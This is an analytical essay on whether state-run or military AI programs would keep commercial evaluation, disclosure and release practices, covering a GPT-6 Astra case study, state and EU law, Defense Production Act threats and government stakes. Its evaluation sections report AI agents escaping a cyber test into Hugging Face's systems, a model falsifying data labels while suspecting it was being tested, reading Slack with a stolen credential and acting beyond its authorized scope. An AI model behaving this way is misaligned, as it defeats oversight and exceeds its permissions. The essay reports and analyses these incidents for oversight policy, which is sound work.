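# Would advanced AI built by governments or militaries follow commercial oversight practices?

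## What are today's commercial oversight practices, and what keeps them in place?

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems in use today. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others train large general-purpose models, test them for dangerous abilities, report the results publicly and sell access. Over a few years they have settled into broadly similar rules for testing, publication and release, referred to here as commercial oversight practices. The companies wrote some of these rules themselves, agreed to others in contracts with customers, and follow others because the law now requires it. Forecasters of how more advanced AI will reach the world usually assume, without saying so, that these practices will continue.

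We can safely assume that today's commercial oversight practices will extend to advanced AI only if the developer remains a company. A state could build an advanced system itself, own the firm that builds it, or direct the firm's work. All three count here as government programs, while a state that only buys a finished commercial model counts as a customer. A government program might keep all, some, or none of the commercial rules. To guess which, we need to know what the rules are and why companies follow them.

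Companies evaluate what a model can do and how it behaves, disclose what they learn to people outside the company, and decide who gets the model, when, and under which safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because this process is well documented, mainly in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the public document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model.

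The card is based on a safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up the research that produces better models). It sets two levels of concern, High and Critical.

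### Evaluation

Testing starts from a written threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severities in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

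OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent, but the score means less than it seems to because in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts then had it attack a browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts were instructed to supervise for safety and offer no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke a build of the browser that turned out to lack some production defenses. It broke the official stable release after 12 more hours, and the kernel in less than 12 hours.

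Irregular, an outside security firm, found more mixed results. According to the results OpenAI published, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. If that was an error, it was a cautious one. But OpenAI made the judgment itself, and a company in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same evidence that the model fell just short.

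OpenAI has the same latitude in testing for biological risks. One of the four tests for the High level has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats. Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert baseline of 80, but it refused to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which seems right, since a refusal can hide an ability. For the Critical level, the company introduced three new tests with this release and retired two old ones. It set pass marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra reached none of these marks, which OpenAI calls preliminary.

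Outside testers work within whatever time and access the company grants. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For Astra, the testers included Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, as well as private firms and nonprofits. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had access to Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long Astra was set to think, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under such conditions are not substantial evidence in either direction.

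Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) takes the complaint further and argues that testing a nearly finished model just before launch comes too late and covers too little. In its view, a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk lies in the monitoring and procedures around the model, which testers can't see through an interface. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself. But a July 2026 incident supports its point about harm before release. OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no check on a finished product would have caught that.

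METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already done a wider kind of evaluation. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies instead of a single product. For the report, METR obtained the companies' most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them.

Companies follow these practices mostly because of their own policies, though customer demand reinforces some of them. A business that gives an agent access to its email and payment systems will want to know how often the agent makes unapproved purchases. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.3 percent in deliberately awkward test cases under the default settings, down from 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customer demand explains that measurement better than it explains the virology questions, since few customers choose a model for its virology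 score.

### Disclosure

OpenAI told the public about Astra's cyber abilities almost four weeks before the launch. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, one day after staff concluded that they "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Confirmation followed on 1 September, and the system card on 3 September.

The card is long, and parts of it are unflattering. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and gives examples of the model overstepping in simulated office work, such as extracting a secret credential from a running service and using it to read Slack messages. A change log at the top lists later corrections. On 9 September, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September, it revised Astra's health scores after finding that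 it had misconfigured the tests. OpenAI also withholds some information. The safeguards chapter summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that the company considers useful to attackers, and the card does not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may still be patching them.

Anthropic's practice is broadly similar. It published its reasons for treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and for keeping the same tier of protections, called ASL-3, that it had applied to Claude Opus 4.8. It also issues risk reports that assess catastrophic risk from its AI systems as a whole, whereas a system card covers one launch. The public versions omit some material. When Anthropic introduced its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, it explained that it removes text that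 would aid misuse, or that would expose commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", which Anthropic itself judges. Similarly, the companies that participated in METR's report approved which non-public facts METR could print.

Companies face more kinds of pressure to disclose than to evaluate. The strongest is legal, since California, New York and the EU now all require companies to report serious incidents. Another comes from employees. Anthropic lets its technical staff read the redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report, so many of them could notice if the public text were misleading. Employees who leave OpenAI are also freer to speak than they once were, because in 2024 the company dropped non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements after former employees and the press objected. Liability probably accounts for some of what companies disclose. The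 Astra card has separate tests for users under 18 and for conversations about self-harm. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI might have run such tests without the lawsuit, but it would have had less reason to publish them.

### The deployment decision

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch, a decision in which no American regulator had a vote.

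The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at this level even inside the company, so the threshold affected OpenAI's work well before launch. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its large reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It encrypted Astra's saved versions, required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and set up monitoring that pages a human who can stop the work. Internal projects that did not meet the new controls had to wait until they did.

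Access then opened in stages, first to a limited set of organizations with the full cyber safeguards on. Security professionals who verify their identity can apply for Daybreak Blue, a more permissive configuration. Astra completes 2.4 percent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit in its default configuration and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. On a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, it fully completes 3.5 percent even under Daybreak Blue.

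A company that hosts its own model can also undo a release. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company can also decide not to release a model at all. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

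Of the three functions, this one has the weakest support, and nearly all of it comes from company policy. Investors probably push in both directions, because a break-in on the scale of July's could hurt a company's valuation, and so could a long gap between products. OpenAI is not asking for anyone else to take over the decision either. Its proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a launch, and if it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

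### What the law requires of companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest case of a legislature writing into law what companies already did. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law bars retaliation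 against employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The duty to comply makes a company's voluntary policy enforceable, but the company still writes the policy. It can weaken the policy if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires official approval before a release.

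Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. OpenAI treats the three state laws as sharing common requirements and bases its proposed federal minimum on them: severe-risk evaluations and mitigations, published frameworks and transparency reports, incident reporting, security for model weights (the files that contain the trained model), whistleblower protection and enforceable penalties. Its proposal adds a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply. The list is a lobbying position and doesn't summarize any one statute. SB 53, for example, requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit.

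The EU AI Act goes further. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Among these laws, the EU Act is the one that gives officials power over deployment, but it covers only models on the EU market and excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes.

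The law regulates disclosure more strongly than the other two functions, evaluation and deployment. Its evaluation requirements are firm in Europe and light in California and New York. It leaves deployment decisions to the company, except for the Commission's power to order a recall.

### A baseline in motion

Commercial oversight practices keep changing, sometimes becoming stricter and sometimes looser, so a forecaster who extends them to government or military AI has to specify which date's practices they mean. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, made that promise conditional. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 relies on companies' own rules, and its revision clause allowed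 Anthropic to loosen this one in the face of competition.

A few months later, the companies paused anyway. In addition to OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Both companies were reacting to incidents with their own agents, and OpenAI was also applying a threshold it had set in advance. Recent embarrassment, with lawmakers and customers watching, may slow a company down as much as a pledge does, though it is much harder to forecast.

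AI companies have been moving toward more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies promise in the Accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the other signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public, even with the Federal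 Trade Commission now running an industry-wide probe.

Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams since October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Those terms took some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

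Anthropic's evaluators are less independent than the bank inspectors to whom Anthropic compares them. Those inspectors work for regulators, who station them permanently in large banks, and the banks cannot remove them. Anthropic picks its own evaluators and pays one of them, Accenture, with which it also runs a joint business. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the lab they assess.

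OpenAI's version came later and looks weaker. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and leaves out the stronger September pledge. If he is right, OpenAI weakened its voluntary commitment within about ten weeks, and nobody outside the company had the standing to enforce the original.

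Astra was released in stages, with a system card and outside testing. Companies follow these practices because of their own policies, their customers, investors and staff, the threat of lawsuits, and a few recent statutes. Expecting the same of a government's model because Astra did it treats commercial launches as the reference class, meaning the past cases that supply the base rate for a new one. Whether that comparison holds depends on which of these reasons would also apply to a state.

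## What forms could a government AI program take, and how likely is each?

How much commercial oversight practice carries over to a government AI program depends on how much control the state takes. In most forms of such a program, a company still does the technical work. The program could range from an agency paying for the same model that everyone else uses to government scientists training a model on government computers and never offering it to anyone. The six forms below are listed roughly in order of increasing state control.

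| Form | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who tests | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company | Company or its cloud host | Company; sometimes the agency, before adopting the model | Company decides on release; the contract sets what the agency may do |
| Government-only variant of a commercial model | Company | Company, often with a copy on a classified network | Company, with checks by the agency | Agency, within the contract |
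| Compelled priority or access | Company | Company | Company; the government may add its own tests | Government, as far as its order reaches |
| Government shareholding | Company | Company | Company | Company's management, subject to any veto attached to the shares |
| State-directed consortium | Several companies, on a plan the state sets | Companies or state, depending on the agreement | Companies and state together | State |
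| State laboratory | Government scientists or laboratory contractors | State | State, or testers it picks | State |

The ordering is approximate, because a passive shareholding gives the state less say over a particular model than a compulsory order. But the state gains more control over how models are used well before it takes a larger part in training them. Even a partly state-owned company, or one under a compulsory order, would still train its own models and run most of the tests. A state could therefore take over the decision to deploy a model and leave much of the company's testing program in place.

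The two mildest forms already exist. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, Anthropic had introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. Anthropic said these models refuse less often when given classified material and went through the same safety tests as its other models. It is not yet clear whether the US will go beyond buying AI from companies.

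### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI development is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He did not give a probability. He thought that a startup could not protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave the technology to a private board once they understood its military value.

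Aschenbrenner allowed that The Project could be, for example, a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. Such an arrangement would be a state-directed consortium or something looser, rather than the seizure of the labs that many readers took The Project to mean.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation reflects what some people in Washington wanted, but it is much weaker evidence of what will happen. The proposal was also milder than its name suggests, since private firms would still have done the work. Leading AI, cloud and data-center companies would have received multi-year contracts, and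 AI supplies would have had top priority in defense procurement.

The main alternative to these forecasts is soft nationalization, in which the government gradually increases its control over private AI developers without taking ownership of them. The argument for expecting this, also from 2024, starts with the size of the industry. Frontier AI had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it sat inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose other businesses depend on it. Nuclear research before the Second World War had no comparable industry behind it. Seizing these labs would disrupt markets and bring years of legal and political resistance.

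The US government would also gain little from owning AI labs outright. It cares most about particular uses, such as cyber operations and weapons development, and about keeping the technology from China. It can control these with smaller measures. Officials could monitor a lab's daily work, vet its customers, require security clearances for key staff, classify some research, ration computing power or buy shares. They would add such measures as their worries grew, and turn to full nationalization only if those failed.

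This argument assumes the obstacles are fixed, and they may not be. A fall in share prices will deter a government that sees AI as an important industry, but it would hardly deter one that believed a superhuman system was a year away and might escape control or decide a war. Such a government would probably find the money and pass the law. Defenders of soft nationalization can answer that governments take years to become that alarmed, and that by then officials will have tried the smaller measures. I find this convincing as a reason to expect smaller measures first, but less convincing as a reason to expect governments to stop there.

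*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a similar path at high speed. After Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. Officials discuss nationalization, but the president holds off. When a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be misaligned, the company and the government set up a joint oversight committee. In one of the two endings, the president uses emergency powers to move rival companies' computing capacity to the leader. China centralizes earlier, pooling its best researchers and chips in a single effort. The scenario shows how one form could turn into another within months, but it describes only one detailed path and includes no estimate of how likely nationalization is.

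Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" as one of four broad futures, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low, since a central project can limit who gets the technology, but the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an internationally coordinated halt, so it is unsurprising that they view the alternatives as dangerous. Their ratings cover how dangerous each future would be, not how likely it is. But they say they have seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could remain stable, and they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance.

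These works give dates and reasons but no odds. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, and surveys of AI experts, do not appear to offer a usable number either, partly because "nationalization" can mean different things. A question about it might resolve as yes when the government buys 5 percent of a company, or only when it seizes one, and those two events would affect oversight very differently. Any estimate has to rely on what governments have done, and there is a good deal of evidence from 2026.

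### Compelling a company

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials had threatened to use the software even if the company did not agree.

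It is uncertain whether the law would have allowed this. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The first puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. The second is broader, allowing the president to make a company accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government used this second power during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has rarely used the power since, and the courts have said little about its limits.

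The strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded. If it wanted Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, it could argue that this is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the order would demand a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

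The government would find it harder to defend an order to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Such an order would also raise the question of whether training choices count as protected speech. In the nearest precedent, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one magistrate judge refused to order it. But the FBI was relying on a weaker statute, so a court might side with the government on retraining Claude.

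The DPA gives the government no clear power to take a company or its weights. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act's priority power also exempts employment contracts, so the government might be able to order Anthropic to supply a model, but it could not use that power to make researchers stay and build the next one.

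Hegseth never issued the order. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, giving the military six months to stop using its services. The two measures seem inconsistent, since the order would have implied that the technology is too important for the military to go without, while the designation implies that it is too risky to buy.

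The threat still matters as evidence, because a company that faces criminal penalties for disobeying, and a court case it might lose, has a reason to give way before any order arrives. Something similar may have happened in November, when Nvidia's board was deciding whether to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the DPA to shift more of Nvidia's production to military work unless the board brought Huang back. A Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said its members did not see the talks as a threat. The board did reinstate Huang, after open lobbying by Trump and Vice President JD Vance, so the administration may not have needed the law.

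Congress could narrow these powers. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026, although the November reports still described the Act as an option. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and restrict Title I. The president already has to find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit is weaker than it looks because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

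In the Senate Banking Committee's February *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat against Anthropic. Warren is now due to chair that committee, which handles the Defense Production Act in the Senate. A formal order forcing a leading AI developer to supply a model on terms it rejects seems perhaps 20 percent likely by the end of 2030. An order that only gives the government priority for chips or computing time is a good deal more likely, and might attract little attention.

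### Buying shares

Government shareholding went much further in 2026. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The government has committed about $10 billion to these stakes, most of it for roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Earlier administrations also bought shares, but usually during a war or crisis and with Congress's approval. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* contrasts the new holdings with the rescues of General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG after 2008. Those firms were failing, and the government promised from the start to sell its shares once they recovered. Intel was not about to collapse, and the administration presents its stake as a lasting strategic holding.

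Intel had less choice about the government's investment than the word "investment" suggests. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board papers from a shareholder lawsuit. According to those papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that rejection would have consequences. The lawyer had leverage because Intel was counting on federal grants. The papers are Intel's own, and the full meeting notes remain sealed, but they make it hard to treat a government shareholding as a milder step than compulsion.

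In June, Trump said his team would look into giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Asked about the overlap, Trump said the economic views of his voters and Sanders's were not far apart.

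OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a public fund that would hold 5 percent of each major US AI company, modeled on the Alaska fund that pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's wealth. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, which relays Financial Times reporting, values the 5 percent stake in OpenAI at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The other companies have not agreed to take part, and the plan would probably need approval from Congress. After Huang's return in November, Trump also said that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, but he had made no decision, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

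The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. When Intel announced its deal, it described the government's holding as passive, with no board seat and an agreement to vote with the board on most matters. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, by contrast, lets it veto certain decisions, such as plant closures. Altman's fund would look more like the Intel deal, while Sanders wants the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. A golden share that covered model releases would let officials veto launches, even if no government employees joined the testing team.

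Ownership also gives the government a financial interest in product launches. CBS News reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. If one agency held shares in OpenAI while another evaluated its models, a finding that delayed a product would cost the Treasury money. Government ownership might also put off foreign customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote that nobody abroad would trust a company that the US government partly owned, and compared this to American distrust of Huawei.

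Several writers now support public ownership of AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, the business professor Sung-jae Kim prefers the Tennessee Valley Authority as a model. That federal corporation took over a disputed dam and power project Henry Ford had tried to acquire. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major communications technology has produced similar calls for central control.

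Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and have signaled that they want to investigate the government stakes Trump has bought, which could slow new purchases. But many of them object more to the lack of rules and safeguards around the stakes than to public ownership itself, and Sanders's plan is far larger than anything Trump has bought. The chance that the US government will have a stake in at least one leading AI developer by the end of 2030 looks like roughly 50%.

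### Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The two federal programs with the most ambitious names are not laboratories for frontier models. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, use the platform to train AI models for science, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

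Genesis is the nearest thing the United States has to a state laboratory for AI. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, so it has long experience with secret work. But the order focuses on scientific research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology, and does not direct the department to build a general-purpose rival to Claude or GPT. The department also turned to companies for help, announcing agreements in December 2025 with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. So far, the department's role in Genesis combines state research with being a customer and partner of companies.

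The Super Intelligence Force is less like a laboratory. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, describes a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

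The force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He named incident reporting a central priority after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department unit that will work with Clayton against fraud and foreign interference.

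None of this gives the force researchers or computers to train a model. It is a group of officials who supervise companies, and its existence points toward soft nationalization. But an intelligence chief leads it and a senior Pentagon official is a vice chair, so if the White House decided to direct frontier development, it would already have a body to coordinate the work.

### The capacity argument against a state laboratory

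Altman said in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that it might be better if AGI were a government project. According to Futurism, he added that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He has an obvious interest in the answer, but the numbers support his prediction.

Money is the first difficulty. The Energy Department's Office of Science, the largest federal funder of research in the physical sciences, has a budget of a little over $8 billion a year. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 private AI deals since 2023 that involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt. The column argues against bailouts, and the deals are partly circular, because companies invest in customers who then buy their products. Much of the money is also committed but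 not yet spent. Even so, a tenth of the $950 billion total would be more than ten times the Office of Science's annual budget.

Buying the existing labs would cost even more. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* puts Anthropic's valuation alone at $1.6 trillion and the price of taking over the riskiest developers in the trillions. Valuations of private companies are uncertain, and a threat of nationalization would lower them, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay fair compensation for whatever it took.

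The pay gap may be harder to close. Most federal civil servants on the general pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, because the law caps their salaries. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Contractors run nearly all of the national laboratories and can pay above the federal scale, but not enough to match such offers. Some researchers would accept lower pay for patriotic reasons or for access to secret work. Others would leave if the state took over their employer, and many of them are foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance.

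In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site that year. Chips are still a smaller obstacle than this gap might suggest, because a government with priority powers can get new ones ahead of other buyers. But the department planned Solstice as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, so it relied on private builders for its flagship machine too.

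Public laboratories can train large models. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, then one of the largest openly available models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, along with its weights, training methods and details of its data. Neither model matched the best commercial systems of its day. A state's model need not be secret, since Apertus came with more disclosure than any leading American company offers. But a civilian university project has little in common with a weapons program, and American proposals for a government AGI project are mostly about national security.

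None of these limits is absolute. The Pentagon spends around $1 trillion a year, so Congress could pay for a frontier laboratory if it made one a priority. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programs alone for fiscal year 2027, with the largest listed sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Time is a harder problem than money, because a new laboratory would have to recruit staff, build or borrow data centers and learn what the companies already know while those companies kept improving their models.

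### Control without ownership

The capacity argument explains why a state would struggle to copy the leading labs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a state can direct them. According to Eastern Eye, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in mid-2026, and lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to extra security measures. The government changed how a private lab protected its models, and for a time decided which foreigners could use them, without owning any part of the lab or training a model itself.

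Chip exports work in a similar way. Mint reports that a January 2026 rule lets Nvidia and other companies sell certain AI chips to China if a share of the proceeds goes to the US Treasury. Officials can already use contracts, export licenses and the threat of the Defense Production Act to influence what a company sells and to whom. But most of these measures affect existing products. To decide the next model's purpose, the government would need an ongoing role inside the company or a plan that several companies had to follow.

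In a state-directed consortium, Washington could pool chips from several firms, place cleared staff in their labs and let the best team train the model. This avoids the cost of a buyout and keeps researchers on private salaries, which is probably why Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission both settled on something similar. It would still need strong legal authority or companies willing to cooperate. Google and Microsoft would be reluctant to give computing capacity to a rival, and the Defense Production Act's allocation power has never been tested on that scale.

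A consortium of this kind seems about 10 to 15 percent likely in the United States by the end of 2030. A state laboratory that trains a model as capable as the best commercial one is less than 5 percent likely. A war with China, the theft of a leading model or an AI incident with many deaths could quickly raise both probabilities. The consortium's would rise first because the people and machines are already in place.

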